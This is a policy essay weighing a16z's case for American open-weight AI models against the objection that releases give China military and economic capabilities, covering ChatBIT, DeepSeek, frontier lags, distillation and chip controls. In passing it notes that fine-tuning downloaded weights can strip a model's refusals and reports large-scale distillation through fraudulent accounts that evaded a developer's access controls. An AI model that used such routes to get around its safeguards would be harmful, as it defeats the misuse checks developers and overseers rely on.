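# Does open-source AI beat China, or hand it capabilities? The a16z argument and its critics

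## The a16z case for American open-source AI

Andreessen Horowitz, usually written a16z, is an American venture capital firm that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz founded in 2009. It invests heavily in artificial intelligence and lobbies on AI policy in Washington. It has long argued that the government should not restrict "open-source" AI models, which anyone can download and run. Since 2025 it has stressed competition with China as the reason. It argues that whichever country supplies the models the world builds on will set the standards and values that come with them, so that country should be the United States. Critics object that China can download American models too, so publishing them gives it capabilities it would otherwise lack. Defenders reply that Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba already publish strong models, so holding American ones back achieves nothing.

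### What it means to publish a model

A language model turns text into numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and ends with a probability for each possible next word. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. During training, software adjusts billions of weights a little at a time until the predictions are good. This takes a great deal of compute (chips and processing time), which accounts for much of the cost of making a model. The result is a file that costs far less to run than to produce.

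The developer of a closed model keeps that file private. Customers send text to the developer's servers, or a partner's, and get text back, so the developer can watch for misuse, refuse requests, close accounts and withdraw the model. An open-weight model, or open model for short, is one whose weights anyone can download. Users run it on their own machines, where the developer can't monitor use. They can also train it further on their own data, at a small fraction of the cost of the original run. This can turn a general model into a medical one, or remove its refusals.

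Open models have mostly trailed the frontier, meaning the best models at a given time. The lag is the number of months an open model takes to match the best public closed one. In *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, a submission from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, Withers (2024) warned that rising costs and secrecy might lengthen this lag.

A developer cannot undo the release of a model's weights, because copies that people have already made keep working even if the developer takes down the download page. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that a16z signed in July with Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others, concedes that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. A licence can forbid some uses, but to enforce it the developer has to find the violator and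 persuade a court to act, which is unlikely to succeed against a foreign military.

Keeping a model's weights private does not prevent distillation, however, because the method needs only the model's outputs. A developer puts many questions to a strong model and trains a second model on the answers, at far lower cost than reaching the same level alone. The July letter defends distillation as ordinary practice and calls for narrower legal remedies for unlawful extraction. Anthropic, which sells the closed Claude models, did not sign. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) recounts that three days after the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations", while stating that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

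Export controls are government limits on sending goods or technology abroad. In AI, they have mostly covered advanced chips and the tools for making them. A government can license a chip sale to France and refuse one to China, but people in both countries can download open weights, so an export control on open weights would in practice be a ban on publishing them.

### The argument in steps

The fullest version comes from Ramaswamy and Perault (2026), in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*. Jai Ramaswamy is a16z's chief legal and policy officer and Matt Perault its head of AI policy. They use "open source" loosely, as a footnote admits, for everything from bare weights to models that come with their training code and data. Reduced to its premises, their argument runs:

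1. Open models are cheap and developers can modify them, so startups and researchers around the world will build on them.
2. Whoever supplies that base influences the norms and incentives of the systems that people build on top of it.
3. China now leads in open models, even though American closed models lead the world.
4. Washington should therefore promote American open models and refrain from restricting them.

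They support the first premise with the history of open-source software, which most commercial software now contains, and with an economic estimate that switching from closed to open models would have cut average prices by over 70% in 2025. This is plausible, but the July letter itself describes a scenario in which organisations are "reserving frontier-scale capability for genuine frontier problems" and using cheaper models for the rest. In that scenario, open models become the base for a large share of AI work, while the hardest tasks stay with whoever has the best model, open or closed.

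The second premise matters most and gets the least support. Ramaswamy and Perault call the supplier's position the "default layer" and say it shapes infrastructure, incentives and norms, but they give no example of a model's supplier doing so. Others at the firm have been more concrete. Andreessen argued in 2025 that values are "baked" into a model's weights. a16z's *Ben Horowitz* (2026), a page the firm posted that April, says Chinese weights carry "encoded values" that will affect how devices treat subjects from Tiananmen Square to free speech. Anjney Midha, then a general partner at a16z, drew a comparison with WhatsApp in April 2025, saying that a billion Indians use the American product because it is good, according to Semafor's *The US must win the AI race*.

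WhatsApp is a strange model for this because Meta runs the service and can change it at any time, a power that a company gives up when it publishes a model's weights. The argument is also in tension with the first premise. If developers choose open models because they can modify them, they can also modify the values, or switch to a better model next year. The best answer on a16z's behalf is probably that most people never change a default. That may be true, but it is a claim about behaviour that needs evidence.

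Midha stated the third premise most bluntly. *Open-source AI is 'China's game right now'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he told a conference in Riyadh in October 2025 that the strongest open models were Chinese, apart from those of Mistral in France and some small specialised American models. He also predicted a wave of American open-weight models within three to five months. Six months later, Ramaswamy and Perault cited download and usage counts and wrote that the trend was still moving the wrong way.

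Ramaswamy and Perault argue that the United States fell behind in open-source AI because Washington frightened developers off. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing regime for AI, and California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to guard against misuse of their models by others. Neither took effect; California's governor vetoed SB 1047. The argument therefore depends on the prospect of such laws having deterred developers, and Ramaswamy and Perault say only that it "likely" did. A commercial explanation fits at least as well. Shepard (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*, notes that developers such as OpenAI concentrate on closed systems because they recoup the cost of building them by selling access. If that is the main cause, friendlier rules alone will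 not produce many American open models.

The conclusion also depends on an unlisted premise, that publishing American models does the United States little harm. Ramaswamy and Perault do not discuss what a Chinese laboratory or army might do with American weights. They rely on the idea of "marginal risk", the danger an open model adds beyond that of a closed one. The transfer objection concerns a different marginal effect, which is how much a release adds to what China could have done without it.

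The firm's founders also argue that secrets leak anyway. Andreessen told the economist Tyler Cowen, on Conversations with Tyler (2024), that stealing a software company's code takes only a janitor with a USB stick, and the 2026 Horowitz page calls secrecy at Google and OpenAI a "delusion". Even if the laboratories are that easy to steal from, a public download lets every company and university in China, not just the thief, have the model on the first day without the effort of stealing it.

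### How China entered the argument

As early as July 2023, Andreessen said on Joe Rogan's podcast that the "exact same person" in Washington who wanted to damage technology companies would want them to succeed once China came up (Mollman, 2023, *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. ‘go very differently’*). But he was talking about American AI in general, and about Chinese exports of surveillance technology.

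When a16z defended open models in 2023 and 2024, its opponents were mostly American. The firm wrote to President Biden objecting to his executive order on AI, and the Press Herald lists the heads of Replit, Mistral and Shopify among the signers. In an interview for Axios' *AI startups and academics get louder in DC* (2024), Horowitz called parts of the order, including its approach to open-source software, "stunningly obviously regulatory capture". *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024) uses "regulatory capture" to mean large companies obtaining rules that startups cannot meet. That November, *AI for Startups* (Horowitz, Smith and colleagues, 2024), a joint statement with Microsoft, praised open models for reducing "power imbalances" between big institutions and upstarts.

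When Cowen asked Andreessen in January 2024 why open-source AI mattered for national security, Andreessen answered that public code is safer because more people inspect it for bugs. He did not mention Chinese open models, and later in the conversation he named Mistral as the leading open-source AI company. Critics were already raising concerns about China, including the investor Vinod Khosla in a public exchange with Andreessen that year.

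DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and Andreessen called it America's "Sputnik moment". That August, *The State of American AI Policy* (Casado, Midha and Torenberg, 2025) listed China's rapid progress among the things that had changed the debate. But according to Ramaswamy and Perault, officials had begun to relax about open models before R1 came out. The NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, advised against restrictions in 2024, and the outgoing Biden administration left open weights out of its last big export rule. The contest with China added a reason for the government to help open models, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has a section on encouraging them.

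a16z still makes the older case. As Shepard points out, the July 2026 letter does not mention China. Its arguments are about competition, cost and customers' control over their own data. Yet it came out a week after the Chinese startup Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the company said rivalled the best American ones, and while policymakers were raising the possibility of a crackdown on Chinese AI. Two days after the letter, in *Ben Horowitz*, Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini (2026) again discussed what happens if a handful of laboratories dominate the field.

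Throughout, the advice to government hardly changed. In January 2024 Andreessen wanted regulators to police uses of AI and leave the technology alone, and his policy staff wanted the same in April 2026. The change of emphasis could be read as opportunism, since the 2023 remark shows that he knew which argument worked. But strong Chinese open models were also a much bigger presence in 2025 than when he was praising Mistral.

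### What the firm asks for

Ramaswamy and Perault's requests come to six main items.

- Public support: officials should speak up for open models, so that developers stop fearing a later crackdown.
- Procurement: agencies should consider open tools on equal terms with proprietary ones. In places the paper wants more than that, since it observes that a known government preference for open tools would move the market.
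- Shared compute: a new institute within NIST, the federal standards agency, would give researchers and startups affordable access to chips, data and testing tools. a16z's *Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise Through Innovation and Openness* (2025), a filing with the government, puts the cluster at about 10,000 advanced processors.
- Rules on harmful use instead of development: this includes no outright bans and no "bans in disguise", such as a duty to revoke licences that are irrevocable by definition.
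- No liability for downstream misuse: responsibility should normally fall on the company that brings a product to users.
- Continued export exemptions: open-source software has historically enjoyed them, and the firm wants AI models to have the same treatment.

The reason given for the last item is that open-source developers cannot control how people abroad use their work. Critics of release start from the same fact. Whether it supports an exemption or keeping the weights in the United States depends on how much foreign users gain from access to them.

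### The firm's financial interest

The firm is open about its financial interest. The same filing describes a16z as "a leading investor in startups and open-source AI developers". *Investing in Mistral*, by Midha, Bornstein and Radovanovic, explains one such investment and lists Midha as a board member at Mistral, the open-model developer Black Forest Labs, and OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models. Mistral and Black Forest Labs signed the July letter.

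a16z has also invested in developers of closed models. a16z's *The Power Brokers* lists OpenAI and xAI among its holdings, and says that companies in its portfolio make up 44% of the value of all AI "unicorns", private firms worth over $1 billion. a16z's *Marc Andreessen's 2026 Outlook* says venture portfolios work by backing "multiple, conflicting outcomes at once". a16z's *The Machine Age Fund* announces $1.1 billion for chips, memory, networking and storage, which should gain from heavier use of AI whoever makes the models.

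a16z has a real financial interest in this debate, but not all of it favors open models. Open models lower costs for the startups that a16z backs, but they also undercut OpenAI, another of its investments. Nearly all of these holdings would gain from lighter regulation, the part of the firm's position that has not changed.

An investor in this position may well choose figures that suit it, and a16z itself produced one of the usage studies that Ramaswamy and Perault cite, working with OpenRouter. This is a good reason to check the premises against evidence from other sources, but not to think them false, since a16z's financial interest does not affect what Chinese engineers learned from an American model. Anthropic, on the other side of the argument over distillation, also has a financial interest because it sells closed models.

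Two claims need testing: that leading in open models brings influence over those who build on them, and that release does little harm because China gains hardly anything it would not have had anyway. They are harder to defend together than separately, because the American open model most likely to win over the world's developers is the one closest to the frontier, which is also the one most worth downloading in China.

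## What Llama gave Chinese military researchers

In March 2024 the investor Vinod Khosla asked Marc Andreessen on X, "Would you open source the Manhattan Project?" Khosla was objecting that open-source AI would hand capabilities to China. Andreessen had accused him of lobbying to ban open-source AI, and Khosla answered that the United States was in a "tech economic war" with China and had to win it (Confino, 2024, *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker*).

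Khosla also had money at stake. His firm put $50 million into OpenAI in 2019, twice his largest previous initial investment in a company. In an interview Joaquin published in *If You Want Something, Try To Make It Happen*, Khosla confirmed that he had lobbied for a ban, though only on releasing state-of-the-art models. He said he would prefer Chinese researchers to do the work on their own.

### Whether the secrets leak anyway

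Andreessen first took the comparison literally. If AI in 2024 was like atomic technology in 1943, he wrote, then OpenAI ought to have security clearances, constant surveillance and armed guards. He saw "swiss cheese" instead, and assumed that China was downloading the American laboratories' research and code every night. He then called every part of the comparison absurd, because "AI isn't nukes, it's math". He described the nightly downloads partly to mock the analogy, and he offered no evidence for them. Horowitz has since made the same claim about leaks in earnest. In its summary of his April 2026 podcast episode, a16z cites the large number of Chinese nationals working at Google and OpenAI as the reason, but their employment is not evidence that any of them took anything.

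Ideas leak easily because engineers carry them from job to job, but weights are harder to steal. A large model's weights can fill hundreds of gigabytes, and a thief has to copy them unnoticed, then do it again for the next model while the victim looks for how the thief got in. Theft is slower and less certain than downloading published weights. Khosla responded to the security point by saying that the government should help the laboratories protect themselves. That seems right, because weak security is a reason to publish only if nobody can improve it, and Andreessen did not argue that nobody could.

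### What a download could transfer

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) gave the objection a more careful form, in a study that President Biden had ordered. NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations*, the chapter on foreign rivals, describes four ways in which American weights could help a country such as China:

- Saved training cost: a company that downloads a model can spend the money on its product instead, and a government can spend its subsidies on something else.
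- Lessons in design: engineers can study how the developer built and trained the model. NTIA cites the Center for a New American Security, which reported that leading Chinese laboratories had followed Llama's recipe to train models of similar quality.
- Private military use: an army can run the model unobserved, even on machines with poor or no network connections.
- A way around chip controls: a country that can download a strong model needs fewer of the advanced chips that Washington refuses to sell it.

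The design lessons depend least on the weights, because Meta also described Llama's architecture and training in public papers. The other three require the weights.

NTIA did not know how large any of these effects was, and called the marginal risk "unknown". It noted that hackers working for foreign states had used OpenAI's closed models even though open ones were available. OpenAI could at least cut off their access. NTIA's full report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), concluded that the evidence neither justified restrictions nor ruled them out for the future. It advised the government to monitor the risks, including the lag between closed and open models, and to be ready to act. NTIA admitted that, under this approach, the evidence for a restriction may appear only after somebody has released the dangerous model.

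The export rule of January 2025 also did not restrict open models. *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), from the Commerce Department's export bureau (BIS), sets out a licence requirement for sending the weights of certain closed models to many countries. The requirement covered models trained with at least 10^26 arithmetic operations, but exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that the threshold would therefore rise as developers published larger open models.

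In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule. The rule was still legally in effect a year later, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by GAO, Congress's audit office. Gayed's *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026) reports that Commerce has since formally repealed it.

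### ChatBIT

The best-known military use of an American open model is ChatBIT, a Chinese chatbot for military intelligence. *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li et al., 2024) described it in a Chinese defence journal in June 2024. It became news that November, when Reuters published *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024). Two of the paper's six authors worked at institutes of the Academy of Military Sciences, the Chinese army's leading research body. Three, including the first author, were at the Beijing Institute of Technology, and one was at Minzu University.

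The team wanted a model that could answer questions about open-source intelligence, which is gathered from public material such as news and websites. Existing models made too many things up, so the researchers gathered about 100,000 military dialogue records online and used them to fine-tune, or train further, a version of Llama with 13 billion weights. They compared the result with Vicuna-13B, a general chatbot that American university researchers had made from the same Llama.

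ChatBIT beat Vicuna by 2.39 points on BLEU and by 1.59 to 3.21 points on three versions of ROUGE. Both metrics measure how much an answer's wording overlaps with that of a reference answer. These gains are small on 100-point scales, and a model trained on military dialogues will pick up their phrasing whether or not it gets more facts right. Overlap in wording therefore can't establish Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that ChatBIT is more accurate and reliable.

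Two sample questions are a bit more informative. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) reports that ChatBIT correctly described the work of the US Army Research Laboratory, which Vicuna got wrong, and gave a fuller explanation of a measure for evaluating weapons. But the developers chose these few examples, and an analyst could answer the first question from the laboratory's website. Pomfret and Pang found no statement of whether ChatBIT had entered service.

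Accounts differ on which Llama model ChatBIT was built on. Pomfret and Pang call it "Llama 2 13B" and date it to February 2023, but the model Meta released that month was the first Llama; Llama 2 came out in July. Cheung also calls it Llama 2 but gives its training text as one trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), which matches the first Llama; Llama 2 had two trillion. Zhang and colleagues call their base "LLaMA-13B", which is how Meta spelled the first generation. Another copy of the Reuters story, in Pakistan Today, has only "an earlier Llama 13B". ChatBIT's base was therefore the first Llama, which was 16 months old when the paper came out.

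That makes ChatBIT an odd test of open release. Meta gave the first Llama's weights only to researchers who applied, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. Andreessen could fairly count this as a leak, although it happened because Meta had shared the weights with many outsiders, not because a spy broke into a closed lab.

The Reuters story also made ChatBIT easy to overrate. It reported that ChatBIT outperformed some models that were "roughly 90% as capable" as OpenAI's GPT-4, and some readers took this as a score for ChatBIT. The figure referred to Vicuna, and it was wrong for Vicuna too, because Vicuna's developers had claimed 90% of the quality of ChatGPT, with GPT-4 as the judge.

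Exam scores show how far behind these models were. *Baichuan2 13B Chat 4bits*, the Hugging Face download page for a model from the Chinese startup Baichuan, lists scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing earns about 25. GPT-4 scored 83.9, Vicuna-13B 52.0 and LLaMA-13B 46.3. On C-Eval, a similar test in Chinese, LLaMA-13B scored 28.5, barely better than guessing. Baichuan's model with 7 billion weights, published nine months before the ChatBIT paper, scored 54.0.

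By the time the ChatBIT team published, a smaller and better Chinese base model was free to download. The researchers may have started before it existed, or preferred Llama because it already had so many tools. Llama saved them some trouble but gave them little that China lacked. Their choice is also some evidence against the idea of nightly downloads from OpenAI, because if Chinese spies did have GPT-4's weights, they had not shared them with these researchers.

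### Other military uses, and Meta's reply

Engineers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, a state aircraft maker, used Llama 2 for something closer to a weapon, a simulation of a plane jamming enemy radar. Llama chose the overall jamming parameters, and separate software agents, which learn by trial and error from a numerical reward, adjusted the tactics from moment to moment. Cheung reports that the combination raised reward scores by about 25–31%. The engineers defined that reward inside their own simulation, so the gain does not measure how much more often real planes would survive. Still, free weights make this kind of experiment cheap to try.

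Cheung also describes researchers at Norinco, a state arms maker, exploring the use of Llama 2 to control simulated troops. In *Artificial Eyes*, a study for the security company Recorded Future, Haver (2025) found Llama in Chinese military patent applications from 2024, including one from the National University of Defense Technology for processing satellite images.

Llama was rarely the only model in these documents. One application on summarising intelligence refers to Llama alongside Alibaba's Qwen and two closed American models, GPT-4 and Claude. Another describes fine-tuning a model through OpenAI's paid interface. Norinco's research academy patented an intelligence system based on ChatGLM, a Chinese open model. Chinese military researchers seem to have tried whatever models they could get, including closed ones.

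Meta responded to the ChatBIT news by saying that any use of its models by the Chinese army was "unauthorized", since its terms prohibit military use. The terms did prohibit it, but they had not stopped the researchers. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, doubted that 100,000 dialogues could achieve much, calling them "a drop in the ocean" when most models train on trillions of tokens. But a downloaded model is useful because Meta has already paid for the initial training, so the Chinese team only had to add its own small dataset.

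Meta argued more persuasively, in a statement quoted by Fortune (2024), that the role of a "single, and outdated, version" of Llama was irrelevant when Chinese companies were releasing open models at least as fast as American ones. Just Security's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race* defends open models on similar grounds. Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, drew the opposite conclusion and called for the ENFORCE Act, a bill that could have stopped American developers from publishing weights at all.

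The Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, agreed with Meta about the old Llama, finding the military's use of it "not particularly concerning" because Chinese models had already caught up with that generation. But like Khosla, it worried about the future, because Meta's plan to keep publishing stronger models could take China to the frontier overnight.

### Weights as stored compute

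A rough calculation shows why the model's strength matters so much. Weights are in effect stored compute: the developer pays for the training once, and everyone who downloads the file gets the result. Meta published the chip-hours for both models below in its paper on the first Llama and in the model card for Llama 3.1. The price of $2 per chip-hour is an assumption, applied to both chips for simplicity.

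| | Llama 13B (February 2023) | Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours of training | 135,168 (Nvidia A100) | 30.84 million (Nvidia H100) |
| Cost at $2 per hour | about $270,000 | about $62 million |
| Arithmetic operations | about 8 × 10^22 | about 3.8 × 10^25 |

The larger model cost about 230 times as much to train and, because the H100 is a faster chip, took nearly 500 times as much computation. A saving of $270,000 is about the size of a research grant. Any army could afford to train a comparable model, since Baichuan, a startup, could.

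Sixty-two million dollars is not much for a state either, but the chips are harder to get. Training Meta's model took 30.84 million GPU hours, which would keep 16,000 H100s busy for 80 days, and the US has barred sales of the H100 to China since 2022. Renting chips has become harder too. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule, in force since 19 November, that requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres providing "significant" compute to Chinese companies. But anyone in China can download the trained model without a licence. Even if Meta had kept the model closed, the January 2025 rule would not have covered its weights, because training took less than half of the 10^26 operations that triggered a control.

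These sums leave out staff, data and failed experiments, so Meta spent more than they show. They probably overstate what China gained, though. Downloading a model saves the cost of training it but not of running it, and each copy of the 405B needs a server with several high-end chips. More importantly, if a Chinese company has published an equally good model, the American one saves a Chinese user almost nothing. The $62 million figure is a reasonable estimate of the saving only if the alternative was to train such a model from scratch.

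### The switch to DeepSeek

By early 2025 Chinese military buyers had an alternative to Llama in DeepSeek. Haver counted over 150 references to DeepSeek in the procurement records of the army and the defence industry by late May, far more than to Qwen or ChatGLM. The number of documents is lower, since one document can contain several references. The first reference dates from February, within weeks of the release of DeepSeek's R1 model. In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, Cheung and Lau (2025) found dozens of separate documents over about six months that asked for DeepSeek-based tools. These are a tiny share of the notices on a platform that posts around 25,000 a day, although few of those notices concern AI.

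Procurement records show what buyers asked for but give much less information about what they got or whether it worked. One contractor, TRS, claims to have sold a DeepSeek-based intelligence tool to army universities. Experts at an army artillery academy judged DeepSeek's R1 too big for small autonomous platforms, and other military researchers complained that the tests so far used too few samples to be reliable.

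Even so, this is good evidence of substitution. The army turned to a Chinese model almost as soon as a strong one appeared, partly for reasons other than quality. Cheung and Lau report that military writers praised DeepSeek for running on Chinese chips and reducing dependence on Western suppliers. Buyers with those priorities would probably have dropped Llama for a Chinese model of roughly equal quality, so withholding Llama in 2025 would have hindered them little.

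The tenders cannot show how much Llama helped before that. In 2023 and 2024 Chinese engineers were copying its design and practising fine-tuning on it, and some of what they learned may have gone into the models that replaced it. The name on a tender also doesn't show whose weights are in the product. Alongside R1, DeepSeek published smaller models made by training Llama and Qwen on R1's answers, so a tool sold as DeepSeek may be running on a modified Llama. In 2025 no American company offered a downloadable model clearly stronger than DeepSeek's, so the records don't show what the army would have done with one.

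## DeepSeek and the claim that restriction is futile

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, published the weights of R1 under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use, along with a paper on how it had trained the model. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out its working at length before it answers. OpenAI had released the first well-known model of this kind, o1-preview, four months earlier, but hid the full working from its customers. A week after R1's release, Nvidia's shares fell 17% in a day as investors wondered whether AI would need as many chips as they had thought.

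Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, puts R1 130 days behind the closed frontier when it came out. DeepSeek's previous model, V3, was less than a month old and had been nearly ten months behind, according to the tracking site *How far behind is open-source AI?*, though the site uses a different index. After R1 it was hard to maintain that Chinese developers needed American weights to make a good model. Defenders of open release drew a broader conclusion, the futility reply:

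1. Restricting American weights is worthwhile only if it denies China something.
2. Chinese developers already have models as good as those American companies would publish.
3. So a restriction denies China nothing, and costs American developers their users.

Meta had used a version of this argument over ChatBIT. The ATOM Project, a campaign for American open models, supported the second premise by counting at least five Chinese laboratories whose open models matched or beat the best American one. Because the count compares only open models, it shows that China would gain little from another release of the kind American companies were already making, but not what it would gain from a frontier model.

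### Which restrictions the reply bears on

The futility reply works mainly against limits on publishing American weights, which the ENFORCE Act could have imposed. Such limits are meant to deny China a capability, so whether China already has it matters a great deal.

A ban on Americans using Chinese weights has other purposes, such as keeping hidden flaws out of American software and avoiding dependence on a foreign supplier. People propose this ban only because Chinese models are good, so the quality of those models doesn't refute it. The ban may still be futile because, as Just Security points out, nobody can recall weights that a company has already downloaded.

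Controls on chips and distillation are meant to weaken the next models China trains. The quality of today's Chinese models is evidence against these controls only if it shows that China no longer needs American chips, or American models to learn from.

### The months a release gives away

Raschka's figures allow a rough estimate of how much capability a release transfers. For each open model, Raschka finds the first day a public closed model scored at least as high, using an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis that scores old and new models on the same scale. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open models, and Amazon's Ergo led the American open models. If Chinese users can already download Kimi, an American release gives them only the months by which it is ahead of Kimi. The two Claude models in the table are closed, so their rows are hypothetical.

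| If the published model were | Score | Days behind the frontier | Gain to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's Ergo | 323 | 177 | none |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | about 337, level with Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 | close to none |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 368 | 0 | up to 93 days |

The 93-day figure depends partly on timing. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and it falls a day further behind every day until the frontier stops moving or a better Chinese model appears. Chinese companies may also have stronger unreleased models, which would make the gain smaller. On the other hand, the table describes a single release, and if American companies published every frontier model on its first day, China would never be behind.

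American open models used to be closer to the frontier. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in July 2024, and Ergo was 175 days behind at its release in December 2026. The argument that restriction is futile is therefore strong today partly because American open models have fallen further behind, which a16z wants to reverse. But if they become better than Kimi, China also receives the capabilities that make them better.

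### Winning without the best model

An American model might win users in some other way, such as on price, but some Chinese models would be hard to undercut. Artificial Analysis (2026) put Zhipu's GLM-5.2 at $0.32 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro at $0.04. Kimi K3, the July 2026 predecessor of K3.1 Pro, was more expensive at $0.94, close to the $1.04 of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that is cheap because it needs little computation is also especially useful to a country that is short of chips.

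Trust is more promising. Just Security cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that R1 became up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a prompt touched on subjects the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. An American bank may well accept a slightly weaker model to avoid that risk, and its trust in the supplier doesn't help the Chinese army. It is less clear that an Indonesian buyer would consider the American supplier safer.

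Licences could help too. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party note in a joint report that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. But a Chinese developer could drop such terms whenever they drove customers away, and R1 never had them. A model tuned for Nvidia's latest chips would suit American data centres better than Chinese ones, but engineers can adapt it to other chips, so such tuning would delay the transfer more than prevent it.

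An American model at about Kimi's level, with better terms and a more trusted maker, could therefore win many users while giving China almost no new capabilities. This is the safest version of the a16z programme, but it is less ambitious than the firm's talk of leadership suggests.

### How much the lag depends on the test

The three-month figure is an average over many skills, and other tests produce very different estimates. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the frontier, while *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts the same model 2.2 months behind. The choice of questions may explain part of the difference. *How far behind are open models?*, which compares scores on 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 8–10 months on private questions and 4–6 months on public ones, which developers could have trained on, deliberately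 or not. If eight months is nearer the truth, an open release of a frontier model would move China forward by up to eight months.

The lag also varies by skill. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one general index, but *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by the British and American testing bodies, found it "significantly below" the best models at hacking. In a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the strongest American models. On 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, it never produced an exploit that would let an attacker run any code they chose, while the best models did so about 20 times.

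Zhipu's GLM-5.3 narrowed that gap within weeks. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the research group Epoch AI estimated GLM-5.3, the best open model for cybersecurity in October, to be six to seven months behind the best closed models. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee are more alarmed, writing that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits at a level comparable to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. They also write that the assumption of a safe six-month lead "no longer holds" in cybersecurity.

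Epoch and the committees disagree less than it sounds. On Epoch's scale, GLM-5.3 scores 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), with Mythos Preview at 165. Epoch counted to October and the committees to September, which explains a month of the difference. They also used different benchmarks, and Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests. Either way, China was about half a year behind in a skill that armies and spies want. The best closed models scored 171 by then, so publishing one would have transferred roughly twice as much capability in cybersecurity as the general average implies.

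### American inputs to Chinese models

Critics also question how independent China's position is. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. O'Brien's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (2026) describes an April White House memo that made a similar charge against foreign entities, chiefly Chinese ones. After Moonshot released Kimi K3, White House officials said the company had built it by distilling Anthropic's most powerful model, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump administration under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026).

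These are good grounds for thinking that Chinese companies distilled American models on a large scale, but much weaker evidence of how much it helped them. DeepSeek accounted for only about 150,000 of the exchanges that Anthropic counted, under 1%, and R1 was already a year old by then. DeepSeek had trained R1's reasoning largely by trial and error, rewarding correct answers to mathematics and coding problems. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning, so there was little of it to copy. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* credits R1 to a laboratory that was "extremely quick to pivot" to reasoning models, and Kimi K3 to good execution on data, algorithms and scale.

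According to the April memo, distilled models look comparable to the original on selected benchmarks but don't match its full performance. If so, China is further behind than the public scores suggest, which weakens the claim that restriction is futile. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that the memo's claim was no longer consistently true, and gives the hacking ability of Zhipu's GLM 5.1 as a counterexample.

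American chips are the other input. In its paper on V3, the model underneath R1, DeepSeek reports using 2.8 million chip-hours for the training run, about a tenth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. This was a feat of engineering, but the chips were H800s, which Nvidia had designed to stay within the American export limits of the time and which Washington barred in October 2023. R1 is evidence that a good team can do a lot with few chips, and also that the early controls let useful chips through.

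Since then the controls have tightened, most recently with the November 2026 rule on renting advanced chips remotely, which is too new to have affected any model's scores. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimate that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Chinese companies have kept up surprisingly well with that share. DeepSeek's models run on Huawei chips, but training on those chips has been harder. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train R1's successor on them and gone back to Nvidia after repeated technical failures.

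So controls on chips and distillation may well be slowing China down, and the futility reply gives no reason to drop them. They don't make it useful to withhold a model like Ergo, because Chinese developers already have Kimi, however Moonshot made it. But the better the controls work, the further China falls behind, and the more it would gain from the release of a stronger American frontier model. Publication would also defeat any crackdown on distilling that model, since a Chinese laboratory could run the weights itself and collect as many answers as its chips allowed, without needing an account that could be closed.

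### The dispute over Kimi K3

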